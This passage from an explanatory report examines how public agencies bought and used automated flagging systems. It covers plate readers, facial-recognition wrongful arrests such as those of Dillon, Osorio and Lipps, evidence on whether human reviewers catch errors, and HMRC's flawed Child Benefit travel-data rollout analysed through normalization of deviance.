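| 50 on poles | On free loan from Flock after the Palisades fire of January 2025 |
| 49 on poles | Bought by the Los Angeles Police Foundation, a charity, with money from homeowners' associations |
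| 139 on poles | Paid for by two city council districts |

The cameras in police cars became the department's most widely used plate readers after it switched on a feature in video equipment it already had. A feature added this way doesn't have to compete with rival products, because the department chose the vendor years earlier for something else.

The department borrowed the 50 free cameras for six months but still had them when the inspector general reported in July 2026. The city attorney's signature line on the loan agreement is blank. Free equipment can be useful in an emergency, and police had good reason to watch for looters and thieves in a burned-out neighborhood. But a free loan can also avoid the review that a purchase would have triggered.

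The inspector general was mainly concerned with privacy and data security, but a department without a proper vendor contract also has nowhere to write an accuracy requirement. In 2020, California's state auditor told the department to strengthen its plate-reader contracts. The inspector general has now recommended that the police commission approve a formal agreement with every vendor, whether or not money changes hands. Biometric Update reports that the department has since let its agreement with Flock lapse, which the company describes as a pause.

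### Who pays for a wrong flag?

When there is a contract, it often makes the buyer responsible for mistakes. Rite Aid's first vendor disclaimed responsibility for any misidentification. The loan agreement in Los Angeles makes the city and its users responsible for all acts and omissions involving the data, and has no provision for liability that Flock causes. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, analyzed thousands of state AI contracts in California, Florida and Utah and found that 77% of the provisions were boilerplate, 5.3% dealt with transparency, and 2.4% dealt with fairness and accountability. Some of the contracts last a decade or more.

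Under terms like these, a vendor earns the same subscription fee whether 29% or 97% of its alerts are right. A mistake first harms the driver at the roadside, and the buyer pays if that driver sues. The vendor's main risk is losing the buyer, but a buyer that keeps no record of outcomes may never notice enough errors to leave.

Vendors can fairly refuse to guarantee precision, since much of it depends on factors they don't control. They have less excuse for refusing to guarantee what they do control, such as the share of plates the software reads correctly from cameras at an agreed height and distance. A vendor that knows its product is good risks little by making such a guarantee, so the buyer can learn something from the vendor's answer before any test.

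### What a small agency can ask for

Trusting the vendor can be reasonable. A company that has installed thousands of cameras probably knows more about them than a town with one IT manager, and a town that had to test every product thoroughly would buy almost nothing. Officials and vendors told Kuehnert and colleagues that agencies may lack the expertise to interpret detailed technical answers. Agencies therefore often rely on certificates of good security practice, but no comparable certificate exists for a model's accuracy or bias.

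Independent tests exist for some products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government laboratory, tests face recognition software that developers submit and publishes the error rates. Buyers can use these results to rule out weak products for free. But NIST does not test the software on the buyer's own photographs, and it cannot include the buyer's watchlist or staff. Agencies could also learn from each other, as Kuehnert and colleagues suggest. For example, Roseville's analysis would be useful to any city that wants to mount its cameras the same way.

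The buyer can then run a small test of its own. Roseville received about two alerts a day, so somebody could have checked the first 100 in seven weeks, spending a few minutes a day. If 71 of them had been wrong, the police could have been fairly confident that the true error rate was between 62% and 80%. That estimate would have been precise enough to justify moving the cameras or canceling the contract.

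An agency that doesn't want to flag real people during a trial can test the system on its own past cases. It gives the vendor old records without the outcomes, lets the system flag them, and compares the flags with what happened. The vendor must not see the outcomes or adjust the software to fit them, and the agency should choose cases the software wasn't trained on.

The share of a system's flags that are correct depends on the mix of cases it sees. Suppose a benefit agency tests a system on 100 fraudulent claims and 100 honest ones. The system flags 90 of the fraudulent claims and 5 of the honest ones, so about 95% of its flags are correct. In real use, only 1% of claims may be fraudulent. Out of 10,000 claims, the same system would then flag 90 of the 100 fraudulent ones and 495 of the 9,900 honest ones, so only about 15% of its flags would be correct. To estimate this figure, the agency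 should combine the test's detection rate and false positive rate with the share of its own claims that are fraudulent.

Buyers can also make some demands that cost no money, though they strain the vendor's goodwill. They can ask what each accuracy figure is a percentage of, what data it came from and whether anyone independent has checked it. Forrester advises treating a refusal or a vague answer as a serious finding in itself. It also suggests that the contract define a reportable error and state how many errors should trigger a joint review.

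A test on past cases is only as accurate as the recorded outcomes. In Michigan, investigators often applied the same rules as the software, so a test that treated their findings as correct would have given a high score to a system that repeated their mistakes. Someone therefore has to recheck a sample of the old cases before running the test.

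## Does human review stop the errors?

Most of Roseville's license plate alerts were wrong, yet they reportedly led to no wrongful arrests, because officers had to read the plate themselves before acting. Anyone can check the seven characters on a plate, but it is much harder to tell whether two photographs show the same stranger. American police have repeatedly arrested the wrong person after a facial recognition search, even where their own rules called for other evidence.

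These searches work differently from live cameras in shops and streets. An investigator submits a picture of an unknown suspect, called a probe photo, and the software compares it with a database of known faces, such as booking or driver's license photos. It then lists candidates, usually ranked by similarity, as Garvie (2023) explains in a magazine for defense lawyers. Someone has to decide whether any of the candidates is the suspect, and none of them will be if the suspect is not in the database.

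### Two arrests after a match

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, used facial recognition to link Angela Lipps to a bank fraud there. US Marshals arrested her at gunpoint in Tennessee in July 2025, and she spent six months in jail, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). *Tennessee woman sues Fargo, city detective over AI-aided arrest* (Ratanpal, 2026) reports that bank records showed she was in Tennessee at the time of the crime, and that she denied ever having visited North Dakota.

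The Fargo police first denied wrongdoing. In March 2026 Dave Zibolski, then the police chief, admitted errors in the investigation and apologized to the community, though not to Lipps. The authorities have dismissed the charges against her, but no court has decided whether the police broke the law. Lipps sued the city and a detective in September, alleging that they treated the match as probable cause (the reasonable grounds US law requires for an arrest) without corroborating it. In December the city asked a judge to dismiss the lawsuit, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

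Alain Vizcay Osorio's case has gone further, with a federal judge ruling that the detective who jailed him can be sued. In August 2024 a man tried to cash a fake check at a bank in Florence, Kentucky. Detective Ryan Kilmer ran a still from the bank's camera through facial recognition software, which returned two men, according to *FEDERAL JUDGE RULES DETECTIVE CAN BE SUED FOR JAILING MAN* in the newsletter Uniting Now (2026). One was Osorio, who lived in Nebraska. At least one of the two matches had to be wrong, and the lawsuit gives no reason why Kilmer chose Osorio. Prosecutors dropped the charges in 2025 after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank.

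On November 6, 2026, federal judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss Osorio's suit. He ruled that the Constitution forbids an arrest based only on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI", according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). He also refused, for now, to give the detective the immunity that had protected Michigan's benefit supervisors. The ruling does not establish what Kilmer did, because a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true at this stage, and Kilmer denies wrongdoing. The ruling does not bind other courts, but it makes it riskier for a detective to skip the rest of the investigation.

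### Jacksonville and the national count

The most detailed account of a failed check is the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), filed for Robert Dillon of Fort Myers, Florida. It concerns the search for a man who tried to lure a child out of a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach in November 2023. A sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office searched for the man's face, apparently using phone photographs of a screen playing the security footage. He told the investigating officer that the search had found a "93% match" to Dillon.

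According to the complaint, the officer then collected several reasons to doubt the match. The restaurant's manager had described the man as a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. On the phone, Dillon denied everything and mentioned a scar running from his hairline to his nose. Plate readers in the county had not recorded either of his vehicles around the day of the crime. The officer put none of this in his application for an arrest warrant. He did include that the manager had picked Dillon from six photographs and written that she was 100% sure. A judge signed the warrant, and police arrested Dillon in August 2024. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. The complaint gives one side's account, although it quotes the officer's notes and the warrant.

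The same sheriff's office had Jalil Richardson extradited from North Carolina over a car theft after another wrong match, the complaint says, and he spent nearly three months in jail. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) describes a third Jacksonville man, "Nick", whom deputies arrested at the supermarket where he worked and wrongly accused of trying to entice a 13-year-old girl online.

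The ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States by June 2026. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* reports at least nine by March. The ACLU's listed examples do not include Osorio or Nick, so its total is probably higher by now.

Any such count is a minimum, because cases can take years to become public. Police in Maryland had an Oklahoma woman, Kimberlee Williams, arrested in June 2021. She lost her job because of the arrest, the ACLU of Georgia reports, but her case became public only in April 2026. Defendants may also never learn that software picked them out. A Phoenix detective did not tell a grand jury that investigators had used facial recognition, and a judge found his testimony misleading, according to ABC15. In a Cleveland murder case, police applied for a search warrant without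 mentioning that they had used facial recognition, the ACLU of Ohio says.

The arrests prove that review can fail badly, but the count can't show how often it fails, because nobody knows how many false matches detectives have rejected. The ACLU points out that in more than half of the 15 cases, a witness picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. But when a witness rejects a false match, there is usually no arrest and so no case to count.

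Human review stops at least some errors. The ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2023) against Detroit quotes an estimate by James Craig, a former police chief of the city, that facial recognition would misidentify people 96% of the time if officers relied on it alone.

### Why a second look often repeats the mistake

The software gives reviewers the hardest comparisons in the database because it selects the images that look most like the suspect. Florida's police database held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. If only one stranger in a million looks enough like the suspect to fool a careful reviewer, a database of that size contains nearly 40 such pictures, and the software is designed to put them at the top of the list.

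A witness who sees the chosen photograph has the same difficulty. Suppose the top candidate has a 50% chance of being the culprit, and a witness would pick the real culprit out of six photographs 60% of the time.

- If an innocent man is among the six for an unrelated reason, such as owning a similar car, the witness might pick him 10% of the time. Being picked then raises the chance of guilt from 50% to 86%.
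- If he is there because software chose him as a lookalike, the witness might pick him 50% of the time. Being picked then raises the chance only to 55%.

The percentages are invented, but the difference explains why the ACLU says the witness's choice in Dillon's case repeated the match. In a brief in another wrongful arrest case, the ACLU (2024) argues that an identification based only on a search result is inherently suggestive. Detroit and Indiana now prohibit arrests based only on a match and a photo lineup.

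Some reviewers, like those at Rite Aid, see no similarity score, and seeing one may not help. The officer in Dillon's case had Dillon's score of 93% but allegedly did not have the rest of the candidate list. A 93% similarity score does not mean a 93% chance that two pictures show the same person. If five other candidates scored 92%, Dillon's score would have meant very little.

Reviewers may also have too little time when a system produces many flags. Checking 1,000 flags a day at 10 minutes each takes about 167 staff hours, a full day's work for 21 people. Five people would have less than two and a half minutes per flag, and one person would have 29 seconds. Anyone who has to approve the actions of a busy AI agent has the same problem. But lack of time does not explain Dillon's arrest, since the officer had more than seven months between the search result and the warrant application.

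Reviewers may also have more to lose by disagreeing with the software than by agreeing. A detective who rejects a match still has an unsolved crime, and a benefits officer who clears a real cheat may have to explain it to a manager. Someone who approves a wrong flag can blame the software. Suppose wrongly clearing a person causes a reviewer nine times as much trouble as wrongly accusing one. A reviewer who cared only about avoiding trouble would reject a flag only when at least 90% sure it was wrong. About 85% of Michigan's automatic fraud findings did not stand, so this reviewer would have approved all of them if they had no other information about each case.

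### What experiments have found

In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) tested how well people review candidate lists from a system that screens passport applications for fraud. Participants made errors on more than half of the lists for adult faces. Passport officers who used the system in their daily work did no better than students. Specialist facial examiners did 20 percentage points better, which is consistent with the error rate of about 30% that the ACLU cites for professionals. Daily use apparently taught the passport officers little, but expert training and careful selection can help.

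A machine's output can also change how people judge what they see. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020), 376 volunteers rated how alike pairs of faces were. Some pairs were labeled with an earlier decision that the faces were the same or different. The label moved ratings by a full step on the scale, whether volunteers believed it came from a computer or a person. Volunteers who saw labels could tell matching pairs from non-matching ones as well as those who saw none, but they needed less resemblance to call a pair a match when it was labeled "same". Telling reviewers to look harder would probably not fix this, because the volunteers were already examining the faces.

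Most of the other evidence comes from outside policing. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from AI. The radiologists classified about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

Training doctors to use AI does not remove the effect either. Qazi and colleagues (2025) ran a randomized trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the cases. Diagnostic accuracy averaged 85% in the group without planted errors and 73% in the group with them. This gap probably understates the effect of a single wrong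 answer, because the second group still received correct advice on half of the cases.

In a larger study of bias, Gaudeul and colleagues (2025), at the European Commission's research center, had about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. The professionals were as likely to follow a discriminatory system as a fair one. A reviewer who sees one application at a time is unlikely to notice a pattern across thousands.

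Other studies are more encouraging. In three Dutch experiments, the last with 1,345 civil servants, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more than a human expert's. This suggests that people aren't especially prone to trust computers, though they may trust both computers and experts too much to resist bad advice.

The best evidence that review can work comes from a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a technical fault had given some families wrong risk scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that the staff screening calls were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. Unlike the volunteers comparing faces, who had only the two images, these staff knew what the caller had reported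 and could look up the family's records. Reviewers seem to catch more errors when they have information the machine did not use.

### Can an oversight rule make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, examines 41 such policies. Green found that they generally assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, which the experiments suggest they cannot. He concludes that the policies fail to catch errors and also legitimize flawed systems, because an agency can answer any worry about accuracy by saying that a person makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on that person instead of on those who chose the system.

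The police cases fit part of this argument. Florence's policy treats a match only as a lead, according to Osorio's complaint, and a template from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025) states that facial recognition alone does not establish probable cause. Jacksonville Beach's written order calls matches "strictly investigative leads", but the ACLU says the order does not specify what other evidence an officer needs, how good the probe photo must be, or what to tell a judge. A department with such an order can say it forbids careless arrests without having done anything to prevent them.

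Green proposes that before agencies adopt an algorithm, they justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public and its representatives would then review the agency's case. He does not propose letting the software decide without people.

Even weak review may be much better than none. In Michigan, fraud findings that had gone to an investigator held up much more often than automatic ones, although the investigators may have received stronger cases. If an agency is going to use a system regardless, removing reviewers because they are fallible would make things worse for the people flagged. Green's argument is strongest where an agency adopts a system that it would have rejected without the promise of review. How often that happens is hard to measure, because agencies rarely record what they would have done otherwise.

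Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems can give reasons, treat the person affected with respect, slow a process down or take responsibility for the result, as well as correct errors. In the three law professors' view, a rule should specify which of these jobs the human in the system has and provide the conditions for doing it. A reviewer who misses many errors may still be useful to an accused person who wants to explain something, but an agency shouldn't count that reviewer as protection against mistakes.

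Even a vague rule can be useful in court. Osorio's complaint uses the department's policy against the detective, and the ACLU uses the Jacksonville Beach order the same way. This helps people only after they have been harmed, but the prospect of such lawsuits may persuade departments to enforce their own rules.

Organizations can also audit the whole system instead of relying on someone to catch each mistake. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes that US courts defer to agencies that have audited their AI tools against set standards for quality, fairness and accuracy. One audit can cover many decisions, which matters because federal agencies report more than 3,600 uses of AI. An audit could have found the discrimination that individual reviewers missed in the European experiment. It would not have shown that Dillon lived 300 miles away, so a system that can put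 people in jail needs both audits and reviews of individual cases.

### How to test whether review is real

A useful rule specifies what evidence the reviewer must find before acting. That evidence must be independent of the flag, meaning it could contradict the flag if the software was wrong. Bank records, phone locations and weekly payslips can meet this test, but a second person's comparison of the same two photographs mostly doesn't. The European Union's AI Act requires two people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, though police can be exempted. Even with two reviewers, both may make the same mistake if the faces are alike.

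Reviewers also need enough time to check each flag and the authority to reject it. An agency can calculate the staff hours needed before launch, and if it doesn't have enough, it can raise the threshold for flagging until its staff can check every flag. Authority is harder to judge from a written policy, but one sign that reviewers lack it is that rejecting a flag takes more forms, approvals or explanations than accepting it.

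The simplest measure of what reviewers do is the override rate, the share of flags they reject. It is hard to interpret by itself. A 5% rate is about right if 5% of flags are wrong, but far too low if 70% are. An agency can test its reviewers by planting cases with known answers among the real ones, as airport security does when it inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. If reviewers reject 40 of 50 planted wrong flags, they probably catch between 67% and 89% of all wrong flags.

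For a police face search, the test could use photographs of volunteers who are not in the database, so the only correct answer is "no match". The test also needs volunteers who are in the database, or an analyst could pass by rejecting every candidate. Reviewers should not know which cases are planted, and the agency must remove those cases before they lead to a real letter or arrest.

Planted errors may also keep reviewers alert. In a laboratory search task, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found that people missed 7% of targets that appeared half the time, but 30% of targets that appeared in only 1% of images. If reviewers respond to software errors in the same way, they will get worse at catching errors as the software improves and errors become rarer.

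Passing such a test does not make a poor system safe. Suppose a system flags 1,000 people with a precision of 31%, so 310 flags are right and 690 are wrong. Reviewers who catch 80% of the wrong flags and reject 10% of the right ones would let through 279 right flags and 138 wrong ones. About a third of the people who face consequences would still be innocent, even though these reviewers did better than most in the experiments.

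## Why are safeguards dropped, and why do failing systems keep running?

Human review is worth having when reviewers can check independent evidence that could contradict a wrong flag, such as payroll records. HMRC, the British tax authority, checked payroll records when it tested a new way of finding people who had moved abroad and were still claiming Child Benefit, but it dropped the check before using the method on tens of thousands of families. *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026), an investigation by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, explains in unusual detail how this happened.

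### Looking for families who had left

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, who must generally live in the UK. After it approves a claim for a newborn, it may have no further contact with the family until the child turns 16. HMRC estimates that fraud and error cost £270 million in 2024–25, or 2% of spending on the benefit. Among the main causes was parents moving abroad without telling HMRC.

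The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, receives passenger details from airlines before flights. HMRC wanted to use them to find claimants who appeared to have flown abroad and not returned. The system matched records and did not learn from data. Its limits were known. Passenger lists include people who booked a flight but never boarded, and anyone who flew out but came home by ferry or over the Irish land border appeared not to have returned. The Home Office advised HMRC to treat a match as a starting point for enquiries, not as proof.

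For a pilot in 2024, HMRC sent the Home Office a random sample of 200,000 Child Benefit claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 who appeared to have been abroad for at least 12 weeks. HMRC removed 79 for reasons such as a death or an enquiry already under way. Experienced compliance staff then checked the rest against payroll tax records and removed 527 who seemed to have kept working in the UK, about 12% of the 4,262. HMRC immediately suspended payments to the remaining 3,656 and asked them to prove where they lived. It found 61% of them ineligible, compared with 50% in its other Child Benefit enquiries.

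HMRC judged this a success. It estimated that the pilot had prevented £15 million in wrong payments, and forecast that the full program, together with some smaller checks, would save £389 million over five years at a cost of £28 million. That is a return of about 14:1, and the government usually expects at least 3:1. But the other 39% of claimants whose payments HMRC suspended in the pilot, 1,411 people, were entitled to their money.

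### What changed before the launch

HMRC had planned to staff the rollout with experienced people from tax credits, a benefit that was closing, but they were not available in time, so HMRC used temporary staff. Payroll records take some judgment to read, since a pension can look like a wage and an employer may be international. At a workshop in May 2025, program staff decided the payroll check was too complicated for temporary workers and moved it from the start of an enquiry to the end, when a family would already have lost its payments.

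The workshop also approved a longer letter for people who had traveled to most European countries. It had 14 pages and more than 70 questions because HMRC had learned from the pilot that it needed more information about people with rights under the Brexit withdrawal agreement. Nobody tested the letter or consulted HMRC's customer service specialists. HMRC believes most of the families received it.

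Another change was an accident. The Home Office searched five years of travel records instead of 12 months. The share of claimants with a match stayed about the same, so HMRC didn't notice until after the rollout had begun. The longer search made HMRC more likely to question parents about an absence that ended before their child was born.

The rollout started in August 2025 with 200 to 400 enquiries a week and grew to more than 5,000 a week in October. HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants in all. A family with two children would go without about £45 a week at 2026 rates. One woman lost her benefit over a flight she never boarded because her child had an epileptic seizure at the departure gate, according to The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted*.

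The slow start could have served as a second pilot. The auditors' weekly figures imply that by mid-September HMRC had opened about 2,000 enquiries and closed only about 240. It then increased the pace more than fivefold, before it could know how most of the first cases would end.

HMRC says its staff, not software, made every decision to suspend a payment. But without the payroll record, those staff had little evidence of where a family lived apart from the match.

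### Was the rollout less accurate than the pilot?

| | Pilot, 2024 | First rollout, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Matches HMRC investigated | 4,183 | 23,794 |
| Confirmed ineligible | 2,245 (54%) | 9,010 (38%) |
| Confirmed eligible | 1,411 (34%) | 8,829 (37%) |
| Removed after the payroll check | 527 (13%) | 5,327 (22%) |
| Undecided in April 2026 | 0 | 628 (3%) |
| Share of suspended claimants who were eligible | 39% | 59% |

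To make the two stages comparable, the National Audit Office counted everyone HMRC investigated, including people the payroll check removed. On that basis, confirmed ineligibility fell from 54% to 38%. Several changes may have contributed to the fall. The five-year search may have brought in more people who had been away and come back, which would make the matches less accurate. HMRC also began to let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, so some ineligible people may have been wrongly confirmed as eligible. The payroll check it brought back was simpler than the original and favored the claimant. HMRC attributes the difference to the phone calls, but nobody has measured how much each change contributed.

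The last row measures the harm better because it covers only people who lost their payments. If HMRC had kept even the simpler payroll check at the start, it would have spared about 5,300 of the 14,156 eligible claimants it suspended, or 38%. The rest lost their payments because HMRC suspended them before making enquiries, as it had in the pilot. Dropping the check made things worse, but the process was already wrong about two in five of the people it affected.

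Early press reports were much bleaker than the final figures. In January 2026, HMRC's chief executive told Parliament that 71% of the suspended claimants were eligible and under 5% were not (Treasury Committee, *Work of HM Revenue and Customs*, 2026). The corrected figures below come from his letter to the committee that September (Marks, 2026).

| End of month | Eligible, as first reported | Eligible, corrected | Ineligible, corrected | Still open, corrected |
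|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 3,673 | 2,500 | 600 | 20,800 |
| November 2025 | 14,994 | 10,800 | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| December 2025 | 17,048 | 12,800 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| February 2026 | – | 13,700 | 9,600 | 500 |
| July 2026 | – | 14,400 | 9,300 | 100 |

One reason for the difference is that eligible families who had lost money got in touch quickly, while HMRC waited months before ending the claims of people who stayed silent. The chief executive had warned the committee in January that the ineligible share would probably settle between 30% and 50%, and it reached 39%. The other reason is that HMRC had mistakenly counted cases it screened but never opened, according to Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026), which summarizes an earlier letter. A National Audit Office press release puts the number of eligible people suspended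 at "over 8000", which apparently leaves out people the late payroll check cleared.

The final figures are also uncertain. HMRC made most of its findings of ineligibility in January and February, and many apparently concerned people who had never replied, whom the chief executive described as "deemed to have left the country". Failure to reply is probably better evidence of ineligibility here than it was in Michigan, since a family that has just lost its benefit has a good reason to call, but it isn't proof. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* reports that claimants in the pilot overturned about 14% of the findings against them on appeal.

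### The repair

HMRC realized in mid-October that something was wrong, as calls mounted and journalists and members of Parliament took up individual cases. Within two to four weeks it had stopped opening enquiries, apologized, given people an extra month to reply and set up a dedicated phone team. It also trained the new staff to run a simplified payroll check, which had restored 5,327 payments automatically by mid-November.

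That repair undermines the original reason for dropping the check. The full check may well have been too hard for temporary workers, but they could do a simpler one after a few weeks. Nobody at the May workshop seems to have looked for an option between the full check and none, and HMRC did not formally assess how the change would affect claimants.

### Who pays for a mistake, and who books the saving?

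The agency's incentives are an obvious explanation. HMRC counted the payments it stopped as savings, but when it stopped them by mistake, families went without the income and spent days collecting bank statements and doctors' letters. By April 2026 HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people, against estimated savings of £60 million.

A financial target of this kind is nearly blind to errors. The return on each pound spent is

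return = precision × saving per ineligible claim / cost per enquiry

The first rollout saved about £6,300 for each ineligible claim. If each enquiry cost HMRC £250 (an invented figure), the program would break even when 4% of enquiries found an ineligible claimant, and would reach the government's usual 3:1 return at 12%. At 12%, HMRC would be suspending about seven eligible families for every ineligible one, and the program would still pass its financial test. Michigan's growing penalty fund was an equally poor guide to whether the fraud findings were right.

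Incentives are a better explanation for why nobody was looking for errors than for why HMRC dropped this particular check. An agency that cared only about its own costs would probably have kept it, because mistakes made work for HMRC too. The agency handled more than 22,500 calls about the first rollout and had to rework thousands of cases. A simple payroll check on all 23,794 claimants would have made more than 5,000 enquiries unnecessary, and would have taken about 4,000 staff hours if each check took ten minutes (again an invented figure).

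The cost of delay was easier to see than the benefit. HMRC's forecast assumed savings of about £128 million in the first year, so each month spent waiting for experienced staff would have delayed roughly £10 million in savings. No forecast included the benefit of waiting. Rite Aid's pilot had a similar gap, since sales lost to false alerts could not influence the decision to expand if nobody counted them.

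### Why the bad news came late

HMRC tracked how many ineligible claims it found and how much money it saved, but it did not directly measure how eligible people fared. It counted complaints only for its Child Benefit enquiries as a whole, and that total did not rise.

Phone calls were the best signal available. In one week of mid-August, calls equaled 10% of open enquiries. In the week at the start of October when the auditors say the increase began, they equaled 13%. The rate was not much worse, but the number of calls had risen from 85 a week to more than 1,100. Some calls are normal whenever an agency stops paying people, and HMRC expected more as it scaled up. Still, HMRC acted on the high call rate only once it involved thousands of families rather than a few hundred.

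According to a parliamentary question to the Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson (*Child Benefit*, 2026), HMRC's data protection assessment had promised weekly meetings to identify problems. Asked whether the wrongful suspensions had come up in this weekly feedback, Tomlinson replied that HMRC had channels for feedback but does not routinely publish it. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether front-line staff reported the problem. In mid-November, after the apologies, HMRC still told the Cabinet Office in an internal report that the data sharing was working "as expected" and predicted that 64% of cases would prove ineligible, as The Detail found through a freedom of information request.

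Northern Ireland is the clearest case of a problem that HMRC could have found in its pilot results. Many people there fly home through Dublin and drive across the border, so the travel data showed no return. In the rollout, 744 of the 826 claimants whom HMRC questioned there (90%) were eligible. An HMRC director told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably covered only about 140 cases in Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the problem to show. But if 90% of those claimants had also been eligible, there would have been 126 of them, compared with about 64 at the pilot's overall rate. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, and breaking the results down by region would have revealed it.

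Kroll and colleagues describe a worse kind of silence in their essay on industrial disasters and AI. Silicon Valley Bank's risk department ran a test that showed how badly a rise in interest rates would hurt the bank, and responded by changing the assumptions in its model. About two and a half years later, the bank collapsed after rates rose. Robodebt's early legal advice, which apparently never reached the department that needed it, is closer to this case than anything known about HMRC.

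The remedy depends on whether the organization buried warnings or never measured the problem. An organization that buries warnings needs to protect the people who give them, and Kroll and colleagues add that an official critic achieves little without access to information and real influence over decisions. At HMRC, much of the bad news was unknown until somebody counted, and protecting dissenters would not have produced the count.

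### A program without an owner

The Home Office matched the records, and HMRC investigated the matches. A cross-government board reviewed the data sharing, but its remit did not cover what HMRC did with the matches. HMRC did not tell the board about the planned changes before the final approval in July 2025, because it regarded them as internal. The board told the National Audit Office that it would expect to hear about major changes between a pilot and a rollout.

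No single senior official inside HMRC was responsible for the program either. An internal audit found that staff had made key decisions at too low a level and without enough challenge. HMRC said the staff had felt "empowered" to make them.

Divided responsibility explains the five-year search well, because the error arose between two departments and each could assume the other would catch it. It explains the payroll check less well, because HMRC controlled that check entirely. Rite Aid also ran its own watchlist, stores and staff, yet left out most of the safeguards. A single owner at HMRC might have asked what the payroll check was for, but only if that person's targets included something besides savings.

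### How a departure from the rules becomes normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan developed another explanation from the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. Engineers had seen on earlier flights that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were eroding, which the design did not allow for. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage looked more acceptable. On the night before the launch, engineers at the rocket's manufacturer argued against flying in freezing weather. Originally, someone would have had to show that the launch was safe, but by then the engineers had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled them. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

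Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The mistake is to treat the absence of disaster as proof of safety. If each flight had a 5% chance of disaster, 20 safe flights in a row would still happen 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). Twenty safe flights are therefore some evidence that the risk is not enormous, but they can't show that it is small.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to the companies that build AI. From Challenger, the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, they draw four conditions that let standards slip:

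- pressure to deliver
- confidence based on past success
- divisions within an organization that keep safety information from the people who decide
- overseers who grow too close to those they oversee.

They argue that all four are present at AI companies, which justify releasing the next model by pointing out that the last one passed its tests and caused no visible trouble. Kroll and colleagues draw lessons for AI from some of the same accidents.

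Both papers argue by analogy. Barkett and colleagues chose three famous disasters, and they acknowledge that such cases show how the drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also concede that facts consistent with drift don't prove it, because the same facts would fit a company that was learning and adapting.

HMRC's payroll check fits the theory poorly, because only about five months passed between the workshop and the first public trouble, with no long run of uneventful suspensions to reassure anyone. The practice of suspending payments first fits better. HMRC had already done this in other small programs, and in the pilot it suspended fewer than 100 claimants a week without much outcry. It then took the pilot's high share of ineligible claims as support for immediate suspension. The practice became a national scandal once HMRC was suspending thousands of claimants a week.

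Rite Aid may fit normalization best, if the FTC's allegations are right. Its employees recorded thousands of false matches, and for years the company faced few consequences. Normalization seems to better explain why a careless practice continues than why an organization adopts it.

Barkett and colleagues also suggest that an organization is learning if it changes its rules in response to new information about safety, and drifting if it changes them in response to competition. A public agency has no competitors, but the test works just as well with staffing and deadlines in place of competition. HMRC wrote a longer letter because of something it learned in the pilot, though it applied the lesson badly. It dropped the payroll check because it was short of staff, even though its only evidence about the check, that it removed 12% of matches, was a reason to keep it.

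### Ignorance, indifference or choice?

An organization that harms people with a bad AI system may not have known the system was bad, or it may have had the means to find out and not bothered. It may also have known and decided that the errors were worth accepting, which Barkett and colleagues call the "amoral calculator" reading. These cases can look the same to outsiders because in each one the system goes live without reasonable safeguards.

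Internal documents from before the launch are the best evidence of whether an organization dropped safeguards out of ignorance, indifference or deliberate choice. If nobody had a sign of trouble, ignorance is plausible. If there were signs but nobody estimated how many errors to expect, the organization was indifferent. A deliberate choice should leave some record of the trade-off, such as a memo that accepts a known number of errors. Missing records are harder to interpret, because an organization can avoid documenting problems it would rather not know about.

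HMRC's decisions don't all have the same explanation. The five-year search came from ignorance. Removing the payroll check looks like indifference, because the pilot had produced the 12% figure and nobody used it to work out the consequences. HMRC's chief executive told the Treasury Committee that the effect was "inadvertent". He did not dispute the chair's suggestion that HMRC had made no impact assessment of the change, and spoke about strengthening governance.

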